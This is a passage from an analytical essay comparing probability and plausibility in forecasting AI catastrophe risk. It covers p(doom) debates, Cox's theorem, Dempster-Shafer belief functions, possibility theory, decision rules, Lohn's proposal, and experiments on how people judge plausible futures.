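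Another difficulty, raised by a reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that people can't ask how likely an AI disaster is if nobody does anything, as they can with a deadly asteroid impact, because there would be no AI if nobody did anything. The reader added that it is hard to imagine companies improving AI without making it more controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions.

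Forecasters can deal with much of this by giving separate probabilities for separate policies, such as the risk if governments attempt a ban and the risk if they do not. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that such figures may be more relevant to choosing a safety strategy than an overall one. Separate figures also leave the political choice open, because the difference between them indicates how much that choice matters.

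Planners who drop probability can close off choices too. If a ministry publishes four scenarios that all include AI tutors in every school, it has ruled out the option of keeping them out and given no argument for doing so. A forecast that gives the tutors an 80% chance at least leaves 20% for the alternative. Because forecasts can also close off choices, forecasters should still state which policies they are assuming and consider policies that would prevent the outcome altogether.

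### Numbers draw attention to the likeliest case

Suppose a mining company has four scenarios and a consultant gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The managers may plan for the first and forget the rest. Users of intuitive logics want managers to prepare for all four, so they avoid saying that any one is more likely than the others.

This is an argument about how managers behave, because the probabilities do not justify planning for the first scenario, which has a 60% chance of not happening. They can also justify attention to the least likely scenario. If that scenario would cost the company £500 million, a 10% chance of it means an expected loss of £50 million, so a £20 million precaution that would prevent the loss is worth buying. A manager who knows only that the scenario is plausible cannot make this comparison.

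People also judge likelihood when they have no numbers. Given a low, a middle and a high scenario, they may well take the middle one as the best guess, and they may read an official "reference case" the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025), yet they wrote of "the median outcome". A median has half the probability on each side of it, so the phrase expresses a judgement of likelihood that is hard to check.

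The argument does support writing the scenarios first and estimating their chances afterwards, because a group that assigns numbers in its first hour may stop looking for other possibilities.

### Numbers make guesses look like knowledge

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would rightly ask for their evidence. Yet people tend to trust a number more than an adjective, because numbers usually come from some established method. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put his personal estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. This is the opinion of one well-informed person, though it looks like a figure an insurer might produce.

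Listeners may also misjudge what a number implies. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought 15% was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They argue that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and that policymakers who hear those numbers come away with only a vague fear.

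They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Such errors matter because the possible loss is so large. With eight billion lives at stake, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. A government relying on this calculation could adopt very different policies depending on which small probability it used.

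Forecasters reply that vague words conceal the same guesses. A group of 23 NATO officers differed widely on what various expressions of likelihood meant. An official who calls a risk "negligible" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and nobody can later prove the official wrong. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, one commentator wrote that Moscow "probably" would not attack, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and another commentator ruled it out. The combined estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. These estimates recorded when opinion was changing and by how much, although one invasion is not enough to establish that 70% was the right number.

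Stating probabilities can also help two people find out what they disagree about. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 10,000 and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. Both would be more concerned if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise the extinction estimate tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. The colleague gives it an 80% chance and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%, having largely allowed for it already. They now know that they disagree about cyberattacks as well as extinction, and they can look for evidence about the attacks first.

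An estimate is especially easy to criticise when it is broken into steps. Grossi was able to correct the fourth factor in Cappelen and colleagues' estimate, which would not have been possible if they had merely called destruction plausible. Grossi noticed that people would probably use AI to oversee powerful AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half of the possible methods of oversight depend on alignment, the chance that oversight succeeds after alignment has failed is 25% instead of 50%. The moderate optimist's risk of destruction then rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is an increase of a half.

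None of this is a reason to trust a probability stated without support. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their methods and evidence with their estimates, and people on both sides of the argument can accept that.

### What a government can justify

A government that restricts what people may do has to give them reasons, unlike a bookmaker, whose odds people are free to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and they think reasonable people can reject every current estimate of extinction risk. Their main example is a restriction on openly released AI models, which anyone can download and modify. It would burden many people and companies now to prevent a speculative harm later. They do not object to private organisations using the same forecasts, and they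 think forecasts of nearer milestones, such as the economic effects of AI, can be useful in policy.

Their test does not support replacing probability with plausibility. A citizen who can reasonably reject a ban based on a 10% estimate can reject one based on the word "plausible" even more easily. It is also not obvious that only restrictions need justifying. People whom an unrestricted technology might kill can also demand reasons from their government, and they will not be reassured to hear that nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit freedom. That is a respectable political principle about who has to produce evidence, but it does not help estimate how likely the harm is.

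They also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement of likelihood. A reader commented that if the estimates are too unreliable to support restrictions, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would backfire.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat their case against the estimates and say more about how to manage without them. They advise governments to prefer robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They expect three groups of policies to help however AI develops: those that strengthen democratic institutions, those that build up research and technical expertise in government, and those that set up early warning systems and whistleblower protections. They admit that a fourth group, which promotes competition and open models, might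 make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they recommend pursuing it cautiously for now.

The first three groups need little from probability beyond help in deciding how much to spend. The fourth needs more. Suppose open models bring a benefit of 1 unit if AI develops gradually and a loss of 50 units if superintelligence arrives, and let p be the chance that it arrives. The policy is worthwhile only if

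(1 − p) × 1 > p × 50

which means that p must be below about 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject these invented values, since they think the costs and benefits are as uncertain as the probabilities. Even so, anyone who recommends the policy because of its expected effects is acting as if the chance were below some threshold of this kind.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) takes a more graduated position. It names three features that each raise the standard of justification for an intervention: acting on anticipated but undemonstrated harms, restricting people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order. It accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted and treats American export controls on AI chips as a modest measure. This position is easier to defend than a general rejection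 of restrictions based on uncertain risks. But officials can apply a rising standard only if they can say how strong the evidence of harm is, and a rough probability is one natural way to do that.

### Using scenarios and probabilities together

Research on catastrophic risks from AI has mostly followed the scenario planners. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that this research usually expresses uncertainty through narrative or several scenarios instead of explicit probabilities, and that governments and companies can't easily use the results to set risk thresholds or choose between safeguards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends building scenarios to find the causal paths from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each one is.

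Ramírez and Selin rejected the choice between plausibility and probability in their 2014 survey. They cared more about whether scenario work makes people confront their ignorance and tolerate some discomfort. That is a sensible aim for a workshop with overconfident members, but it is less useful to someone choosing between two precautions, because a very unlikely scenario can be just as uncomfortable as a likely one.

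Stephen Millett, a futurist who worked for many years at the American research organisation Battelle, argued in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009) that planners can attach probabilities to scenarios as long as everyone understands that the probabilities are judgements, not measured frequencies.

Granger Morgan and David Keith went further in a 2008 paper on projections of energy use and carbon emissions, arguing that detailed storylines without probabilities tend to make people overconfident. The more detail a writer adds, the more probable the story seems, and the harder it becomes to imagine other routes to the same result. A reader absorbed in a story about cheap solar power may not consider that emissions could fall just as far because of a long recession or a boom in nuclear energy. Morgan and Keith wanted analysts to start with the decision to be made, then estimate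 probabilities for the quantities that matter to it. Someone building a sea wall, for example, needs to know the chance that the water will rise by more than a metre, whatever the cause.

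## Formal theories of plausibility and what can be decided with them

In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox published a theorem suggesting that plausibility scores that fit together consistently are usually probabilities on another scale. This applies even if a planner scores scenarios from 0 to 10 and thinks the scores have nothing to do with probability. To treat plausibility as something different, one has to give up one of Cox's premises. Several formal theories do so, and they can lead to different decisions.

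### Cox's theorem

Let b(B given A) be a number for how strongly someone believes B once they know A. Cox made two main assumptions about this number, as the computer scientist Joseph Halpern explains in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*. One is that belief in B fixes belief in its opposite, so that anyone who knows how strongly a planner expects rain can work out how strongly the planner expects a dry day. The other is that belief in B and C together depends only on belief in B and on belief in C once B has happened:

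b(not B given A) = S[b(B given A)]

b(B and C given A) = F[b(B given A), b(C given A and B)]

Cox required only that S and F be smooth functions. He concluded that some rescaling g turns b into a probability. The rescaled numbers obey the multiplication rule for conjunctions, and those for B and for not-B add up to 1.

Suppose a planner gives a coin landing heads a plausibility of 0.25, tails 0.25, and two heads in a row 0.0625. Each score is the square of the ordinary probability (0.5, 0.5 and 0.25), so the planner is still using probability, but on a different scale. This is why the scores for heads and tails add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

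Cox's premises are stronger than they look. Using a single number implies that a person can compare any two claims, however unrelated, and say which they believe more. Only the smoothness condition excludes a set of beliefs described by the French computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, which satisfies both main assumptions but cannot be rescaled into probability. It gives a conjunction the smaller of the numbers assigned to its two parts.

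*A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 1999) showed that even smooth functions are not enough when the list of possible outcomes is finite. Someone judging a three-step story can combine the first two steps and then add the third, or combine the last two and add the first. Cox's proof requires F to give the same answer either way for all numbers, but with a finite list the person's beliefs guarantee this only for some. Halpern constructed a case with twelve outcomes in four groups of three. With ordinary probabilities, 3/5 × 5/11 × 11/19 equals 3/19 in either order. Halpern arranged the beliefs so that each pairwise combination appears in a different group, then slightly lowered one of them. One order still gives 3/19 but the other gives slightly less, so no rescaling can turn these beliefs into probabilities.

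Others have repaired the theorem by adding premises. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, require that the same rules still work when someone considers a repeat of the same event. This extends the theorem to simple cases such as rolling two dice, which most earlier correct proofs did not cover. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) derives a similar result for finite cases by requiring a theory of belief to preserve certain properties of ordinary logic. *The Inference Framework* (2022) replies to Halpern that people can use a continuous scale for a finite list of claims and leave most of its values unused. That is true, but a group that rates scenarios only as "low", "medium" or "high" has no continuous scale, and Halpern noted that every version of the theorem he knew rules out a scale with finitely many grades.

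None of this gives planners much reason to abandon probability. The beliefs in Halpern's example are very close to ordinary probabilities, and Halpern suspected that all such exceptions are close in some sense. He also pointed out that there are many other justifications for using probability, including a betting argument from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if AI progress slows, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. An opponent can sell them both tickets for £1.20 and pay out £1 whatever happens, so the buyer is certain to lose 20p. De Finetti showed that people who want to avoid such certain losses must set prices that obey the rules of probability. His argument does not cover people who decline to bet at all, and some of the alternatives to probability start from that case.

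### Belief and plausibility as two numbers

The American statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory that gives each claim two numbers. A person divides a total weight of 1, called mass, among sets of outcomes according to the evidence. Mass on a set supports the claim that the truth is somewhere in the set, without favouring any member of it. The belief in a claim, Bel, is the total mass on sets that guarantee it, while its plausibility, Pl, is the total mass on sets that leave it possible. The two are related by

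Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

Belief in A and belief in not A may add up to less than 1, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes the shortfall as a measure of ignorance. The woman betting on two tennis matches can now record the difference between them. She assigns each player's victory a belief and a plausibility of 0.5 in the match between players she knows well, and a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 in the other match.

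The two numbers also correspond to the weak and strict tests of consistency with present knowledge. A scenario has a plausibility of 1 if nothing known counts against it, which is the weak test. Wiek and colleagues set the strict test, that something known must support the scenario, and this requires a belief above 0.

In an invented example, AI progress can take four paths, labelled using scenarios by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Evidence about chip supplies puts a mass of 0.5 on the set {slows, continues}. Evidence about AI systems' help with research puts 0.3 on {continues, accelerates}. The remaining 0.2 is on the set of all four paths, so it supports none of them in particular.

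| Path | Belief | Plausibility | Betting probability if each mass is split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Slows | 0 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Continues | 0 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Accelerates | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

All four beliefs are zero because no piece of evidence supports a single path on its own. The evidence does support groups of paths. Belief that progress will not stall is 0.8, so the plausibility of stalling is only 0.2. The plausibilities add up to 2.4, so they can't be read as shares of a total probability of 1.

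If we read each pair of numbers as the lowest and highest probability that fits the evidence, acceleration has a probability between 0 and 50%. But a more plausible path need not be more probable. Slowing is more plausible than acceleration, yet a 50% chance that progress continues, a 50% chance that it accelerates, and no chance that it slows would fit all the evidence.

There are other readings too. Smets (2000) lists five interpretations of belief functions and blames much of the confusion about them on calling them all Dempster-Shafer theory. In Smets's own version, people hold beliefs in Dempster and Shafer's form but convert them into ordinary probabilities when they have to bet. The usual conversion splits each mass equally among the members of its set, as in the table's last column, so the result depends on how finely the list is divided. If the group splits "accelerates" into "accelerates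 gradually" and "accelerates suddenly" without learning anything new about AI, the combined betting probability of acceleration still rises from 0.20 to 0.28.

Acting on the beliefs directly has its own problem, which Pearl (1990) illustrates in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and she will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter has no idea, so he tosses a coin. Paul reasons that he has a 50% chance of winning whichever sandwich it is. But his belief in winning, in the technical sense, is zero, because neither result of the toss guarantees a win while the sandwich is unknown. If Mary tells him which sandwich it is, his belief rises to 0.5, whether it is ham or turkey. If Paul valued the bet by his belief, he would pay Mary to tell him, even though he already knows that either answer will leave him with a 50% chance.

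Pearl, an American computer scientist, explains that this kind of belief measures the chance that the evidence proves a claim, which is different from the chance that the claim is true. A doctor deciding on treatment usually needs to know how likely the patient is to have the disease, not how likely the tests are to prove it.

### Possibility theory and long stories

Possibility theory grew out of attempts to describe vague words such as "tall". It gives each claim a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two:

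Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

If the four paths have possibilities of 0.2, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the claim that progress will either slow or accelerate has a possibility of 0.7. In Dempster and Shafer's theory, the same claim has a plausibility of 1.0, because all three masses are compatible with it. The maximum rule discards information that matters for ordinary chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the natural way to describe a fair coin is to give both heads and tails a possibility of 1, which does not distinguish it from a coin that nobody has examined.

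Each claim also has a degree of necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite. Here the rule for conjunctions takes the smaller number:

N(A and B) = min(N(A), N(B))

The earlier story has ten independent steps, each rated 0.8. If the ratings are probabilities, the whole story has a probability of only about 0.11. If they are degrees of necessity, it has a necessity of 0.8. If they are degrees of possibility, its possibility is at most 0.8, and exactly 0.8 when the steps are treated as unrelated. Under the minimum rule, a story with a hundred such steps would still get 0.8 and would outrank a two-step story with both steps rated 0.7. The two-step story would have a probability of 0.49 if its ratings were probabilities of independent steps.

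The minimum identifies a story's weakest step, and a defender could answer that it was never meant to measure how often such stories come true. Knowing the weakest step is useful, since a workshop with one afternoon should probably spend it there. But if the minimum is used to decide which scenarios to admit, a writer can add as many steps as they like without penalty, and readers already tend to find detailed stories more convincing than they should.

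Dempster and Shafer's theory measures a story's plausibility separately from belief in it. If each step of a ten-step story has 0.8 of evidence for it and the remaining 0.2 is ignorance, belief in the whole story falls to about 0.11, as with probability. Its plausibility stays at 1, however many steps are added, because there is no evidence against any of them. If the 0.2 is instead evidence against each step, the plausibility of the ten-step story also falls to about 0.11. Plausibility in this sense therefore depends on how much contrary evidence people have looked for and found.

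### Potential surprise

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle had worked out a related theory in the 1940s and 1950s. He asked people to imagine that an outcome had occurred while they still saw the world as they do today, and to say how surprised they would be. Their answers fall on a scale from zero, for something that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for something that seems impossible. Shackle's theory is close to Nordmann's test for a plausible future, but it also includes a scale and a way of making decisions.

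Derbyshire argues in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that Shackle's theory can supply the theory that scenario planners lack. Shackle wrote to Michael Jefferson, then Shell's chief economist, that his own ideas and Shell's scenarios had an "essential unity".

Someone using the theory imagines several outcomes for each strategy and considers how large each gain or loss would be and how much it would surprise them. They then pick the one gain and the one loss that most attract their attention, called the focus outcomes. An enormous but astonishing loss may matter less than a moderate, less surprising one. They compare the strategies by their pairs of focus outcomes and choose according to how much risk they will accept. Derbyshire sees the same way of thinking in intuitive logics, which uses extreme but plausible outcomes.

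Derbyshire takes two arguments against probability from Shackle. The first concerns crucial decisions, which change the circumstances so much that nobody can face the same choice again. When Shell decided to cut its refining capacity in the 1970s, for example, it could not run a series of trials to see how often that worked. This is a good argument against relying on frequencies, but Derbyshire accepts that it may not apply to subjective probabilities, and relies on the second argument to reject those.

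The second argument, which Shell's planners used, is that the list of outcomes is never complete. Potential surprise avoids this problem because the ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total. If the group studying the four AI paths thinks of a fifth, in which a treaty halts the largest training runs, they can rate how much the treaty would surprise them and leave the other four ratings alone. With probabilities, they would have to lower the existing figures to make room for the fifth path, and Derbyshire thinks this makes probability impractical when people keep discovering new possibilities.

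That conclusion is too strong. Shackle regarded a catch-all category as merely an admission that the list is incomplete, but the group's list is incomplete. If the group had left no room for other paths, lowering the other four figures corrects that mistake.

Shackle's theory also has a serious weakness as a guide to decisions. Suppose one data centre could fail in only one way, at a cost of £200 million, and another could fail in five separate ways, each as costly and as surprising as the first centre's failure. Their focus losses are identical, so if their focus gains are too, the theory treats them as equally good. Any investor would prefer the first. Derbyshire adds that people's errors about conjunctions support Shackle's view that they think in terms of plausibility, but this is evidence about how people reason rather than how they should.

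### Buying a safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100. Someone who maximises expected value buys it only if the loss has a probability above 1%. To decide, they need to know only whether the probability is above 1%.

Minimax regret, a decision rule that the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, requires no probabilities. The regret of an action in a given scenario is the difference between its outcome and the outcome of the best action in that scenario. The rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

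| Choice | Regret if the threat is real | Regret if it is not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the safeguard | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Do not buy it | 99 | 0 | 99 |

The rule favours buying, and would do so even if the threat had a one-in-a-billion chance of being real. But the decision depends entirely on the planning group's vote about plausibility. If the group removes the threat from its list as implausible, the largest regret from not buying becomes 0 and the rule favours keeping the money.

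The group can also reverse the result by adding a scenario. Suppose someone suggests that attackers might take over the safeguard and use it to cause a loss of 200. Buying could then lead to a regret of 201, so the rule favours not buying. The group cannot object that this scenario is far less likely than the original threat, because it has given up judging likelihood. Minimax regret is more reasonable when everyone agrees on the list of scenarios and none of them is far-fetched.

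Plausibility in Dempster and Shafer's sense can sometimes settle whether to buy a safeguard by setting an upper limit on the expected loss. Suppose the loss of 100 occurs only if AI progress accelerates, which has a plausibility of 0.5. If we read that as the highest probability that fits the evidence, the expected loss is at most 50, so a safeguard costing 60 is too expensive. The evidence doesn't settle whether to buy a safeguard costing 1, because the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

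Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, is a middle course. Analysts start with a proposed policy and use computer models to test it under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They find the conditions in which it does badly and look for changes that would improve its performance. They consider probability only at the end, when they ask how likely those conditions would have to be for a different policy to be preferable.

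Suppose the loss could be anything from 10 to 1,000, and the safeguard has between a 50% and a 100% chance of working. The probability at which it breaks even is

cost ÷ (loss × chance that the safeguard works)

If a safeguard costs 1 and works half the time, buying it to prevent a loss of 10 is justified only if the threat has at least a 20% chance of being real. If the loss is 1,000 and the safeguard is reliable, a 0.1% chance is enough. If the loss is 100 and the safeguard works half the time, the threshold is 2%, so a board whose members put the chance anywhere from 5% to 30% can approve the purchase without settling their disagreement.

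This method uses probabilities only where they affect the choice, which avoids needless argument about them. It still depends on people choosing sensible ranges for the models. Readers may also mistake a count of model runs for a probability. If a policy fails in 3% of the runs, its real chance of failure may be quite different, because the 3% depends on which combinations the analysts tried. And the method cannot help a board whose members' estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, with some putting the threat at 0.1% and others at 25%.

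### Lohn's proposal for AI risk

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, begins with a study in which sceptics gave an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.001 and a "concerned" group gave it 0.25. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability hides the difference between the two. Lohn recommends also using Dempster and Shafer's belief and plausibility.

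Lohn's main illustration is a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is certain to have a star. The plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars. A person asked for a probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides they have seen.

For AI, Lohn proposes that experts state three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief in catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I. The brief obtains a probability by leaving out the ignorance:

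p = C ÷ (C + N)

Two experts who both say 25% could therefore mean very different things. One might hold [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance and a plausibility of 0.25. The other might hold [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with almost no evidence either way and a plausibility of 0.997.

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. These are good questions and easy to ask. The brief points out that the sceptics and the concerned group could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. They would then do better to discuss the reasons for expecting safety than to repeat the arguments for danger. Lohn thinks the two groups probably also differed about the evidence for catastrophe, but nobody had asked them in a way that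 would settle it.

The brief's arithmetic is less convincing. One of the four AI paths must happen, yet the brief's formula gives none of them a probability above zero. Stalling, slowing and accelerating each get 0 because no evidence supports any of them individually. For continuing, C and N are both 0, so the formula gives no answer.

The formula goes wrong in the other direction when there is no contrary evidence. An expert with some reason to expect catastrophe and nothing against it might hold [0.15, 0, 0.85], which the formula turns into a probability of 100%. It also gives 100% for the ten-step story if each step has 0.8 of evidence in its favour and the rest is ignorance, although belief in the whole story is only 0.11. Leaving out ignorance amounts to assuming that the unknown evidence would divide in the same proportions as the known evidence. That may be reasonable for the sides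 of a die, but not when the known evidence is slight or one-sided.

An analyst who combines expert judgments has further choices to make. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. The analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance or evidence against catastrophe, or whether to treat the experts as only partly reliable. The analyst also needs a rule for conflicting evidence. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left, while a rule from the American computer scientist Ronald Yager counts the conflict as ignorance.

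| How the analyst treats the experts | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remainder is evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The remainder is evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

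The same two statements can thus produce a belief from 0.03 to 0.32. Asking the experts Lohn's extra questions would reduce this variation, since they could say how much of the remainder was ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If twenty experts each had 15% confidence and no contrary evidence, the rules would give a combined belief of 96%, which would be absurd if they had all read the same papers. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, whose result is close to an average.

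The brief does not explain how to make a decision with these numbers. Suppose the safeguard costs 1 and averts a loss of 100, and the expert holds [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. If a company multiplies the loss by the expert's belief, the safeguard saves 0.1, which is less than it costs, but if the company uses the plausibility, the safeguard saves 99.7. Lohn suggests that large plausibilities might motivate "more aggressive policy action". But total ignorance gives every claim a plausibility of 1, so a government that acted on plausibility alone would respond most strongly to dangers that nobody had investigated.

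Lohn admits that the rules for combining evidence can give strange and varied results, that experts may find belief and plausibility as hard to estimate as probability, and that accuracy is not the main reason for the proposal. Its aim is to help people think and communicate more clearly about risk. The brief quotes Pearl's praise of belief functions as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in the next sentence, Pearl argues that the available ways of turning that evidence into beliefs fit for decisions cannot use this richness.

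## Experiments on how people judge plausible and probable futures

Planners who ask a group for plausible outcomes usually hope to get a wider range than if they asked for probable ones. In September 2021, Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether this works on 264 English-speaking graduates, recruited online and paid £3 each. Asking for "plausible" values widened the range slightly at most, while asking for "surprising" values widened it much more, at least for house prices.

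### Plausible, probable and surprising values

The experiment imitated the step of intuitive logics in which a group picks two extreme outcomes for each factor. After a short training session, participants studied diagrams of the causes that might raise or lower monthly deaths from COVID-19 in England and the median UK house price. They saw the values for August 2021 (2,989 deaths and £264,244), then gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for house prices in August 2022. One group had to give "surprising" values, another "plausible" values and a third "probable" values. Everyone saw a simple diagram for one subject and a complex diagram for the other, because the researchers expected a longer list of causes to make people less certain.

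The table gives the average distance between the high and low answers.

| Word in the question | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 39,935 | 10,120 | £174,251 | £212,619 |
| Plausible | 4,032 | 10,739 | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Probable | 5,123 | 5,172 | £66,413 | £85,378 |

The complexity of the diagram had no statistically detectable effect. The researchers compared the words using d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. "Surprising" produced wider ranges than "plausible", with a d of 0.66 for house prices and 0.29 for deaths. "Plausible" produced wider ranges than "probable", with a d of only 0.27 for house prices and 0.19 for deaths.

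The last two differences could be due to chance. If "plausible" and "probable" had the same effect, a gap at least as large would occur about 4% of the time for house prices (p = 0.039) and 10% of the time for deaths (p = 0.102). The house-price result passes the usual 5% threshold, although Derbyshire and colleagues write in their abstract that the two words did not produce significantly different values. But the result is fragile, because the p-values fit a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction. A test that counted differences in either direction would give about 0.08 for house prices.

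This is weak evidence that "plausible" widens people's thinking, but it is not evidence that the two words are equivalent. The researchers chose their sample size to detect medium effects. With about 88 people per word, they would miss a true difference of 0.2 more than half the time. The results are consistent with anything from no widening to a moderate amount, and they make a large effect unlikely.

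Asking for surprising numbers instead of plausible ones clearly widened the ranges for house prices, but the effect was much less clear for deaths. With the complex diagram, people who gave plausible numbers of deaths had slightly wider ranges than people who gave surprising ones. The very high average for the simple diagram seems to come from a few enormous answers, since the standard deviation there was about three times the average. It is also unclear how useful wider ranges would be, because Derbyshire and colleagues measured how far apart the answers were but not how sensible they were. Asking for a surprising number more or less tells people to move away from the figure in front of them, and someone could comply by naming a number of deaths that no epidemic could cause.

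The participants were also unlike a real planning group. They were not experts in epidemics or housing, they worked alone, and they finished in about 20 minutes, while a workshop might last several days. The question asked for a "plausible" high or low value but left out the word "extreme", which intuitive logics includes. Some management scholars reject such experiments because they strip away the complexity of real organisations. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, reply that researchers can learn something by testing one part of a process at a time, and that few scenario methods have been tested for effectiveness. That is a fair defence of this experiment, which tested a single word. But the experiment does not show whether a group that argues about what is plausible ends up with wider ranges than its members began with.

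### What people take "plausible" to mean

At the end of the experiment, participants said how much they agreed with eleven statements about their own group's word, such as that it describes an outcome that is likely, that has happened many times before, or that follows from a compelling story. The researchers then looked for statements that people tended to answer alike.

In the "surprising" group, statements about likelihood and good stories formed a single cluster, which amounted to "unsurprising". The other two groups told the two kinds of statement apart. For the "plausible" group, one cluster contained likelihood, strong evidence and frequent occurrence in the past, and another contained a compelling story, coherent causes and the absence of obstacles. Compatibility with prior knowledge did not clearly belong to either cluster.

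Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people interpret "probable" and "plausible" similarly, but the two groups that had just used those words seem to have distinguished them. The clusters come close to two of the four senses of "plausible", modest likelihood and coherence as a story. The analysis can't settle what people mean by the word, because it shows which answers rise and fall together, not which statements people thought were true of a plausible outcome. Perhaps people can tell a good story from a likely event but give similar numbers when asked for either, which would fit both parts of the experiment.

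In experiments reported in *A Model of Plausibility*, Connell and Keane (2006) asked people to read two short sentences and rate the plausibility of the events from 0 to 10. In one example, the first sentence said that a dress snagged on a nail, and the second said something about the silk. Pairs averaged 7.8 when the first event caused the second (the silk ripped), 5.5 when the second sentence described a feature of something in the first (the silk was priceless), 4.2 when the second event merely came afterwards (the silk glittered), and 2.0 when the two had no obvious connection (the silk shrank).

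Connell and Keane explain this by how well a story fits what people already know. A story is highly plausible if several pieces of knowledge support it, the explanation is short, and people do not have to invent anything to make it work. They wrote a computer program that searches a store of everyday knowledge for connections between a story's two sentences. It gives a higher score when it finds more connections, the connections are shorter, and fewer of them need an object that neither sentence mentions. If a waitress drops a cup and it smashes, the program finds eleven connections and scores the story 8.7, while people gave it 9.8. If the cup floats, the program finds no connection and scores the story 0, while people gave it 2.0. Over 60 pairs of sentences, the program's scores accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's average ratings.

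These ratings seem to measure both consistency with present knowledge and coherence, which are hard to separate because people need to know something about cups and floors to see that the story is coherent. Likelihood seems to matter less. A cup that a waitress drops may well glisten, yet people rated that story only 4.2. But Connell and Keane did not ask how probable the events were, so the comparison is only suggestive.

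If the theory also holds for technology, people will tend to find a scenario implausible when it includes a machine that doesn't exist yet, even if someone is likely to build it. An engineer who knows of three ways to build the machine would find the scenario more plausible than a manager who knows of none. These predictions go beyond the evidence, which consists of two-sentence stories about everyday events. Connell and Keane saw no obstacle in principle to applying the model to longer texts, but they had not tried this.

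A case study by Walton, O'Kane and Ruwhiu (2019) suggests that planners also judge plausibility by consistency with what they know. According to Derbyshire and colleagues' summary, people in a scenario exercise judged plausibility by "what has gone on before" and openly used their own past experience as a guide. A case study can't establish how common this habit is, but this one observed people building scenarios, which the experiments with cups and house prices did not.

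### Detailed stories seem likelier than their parts

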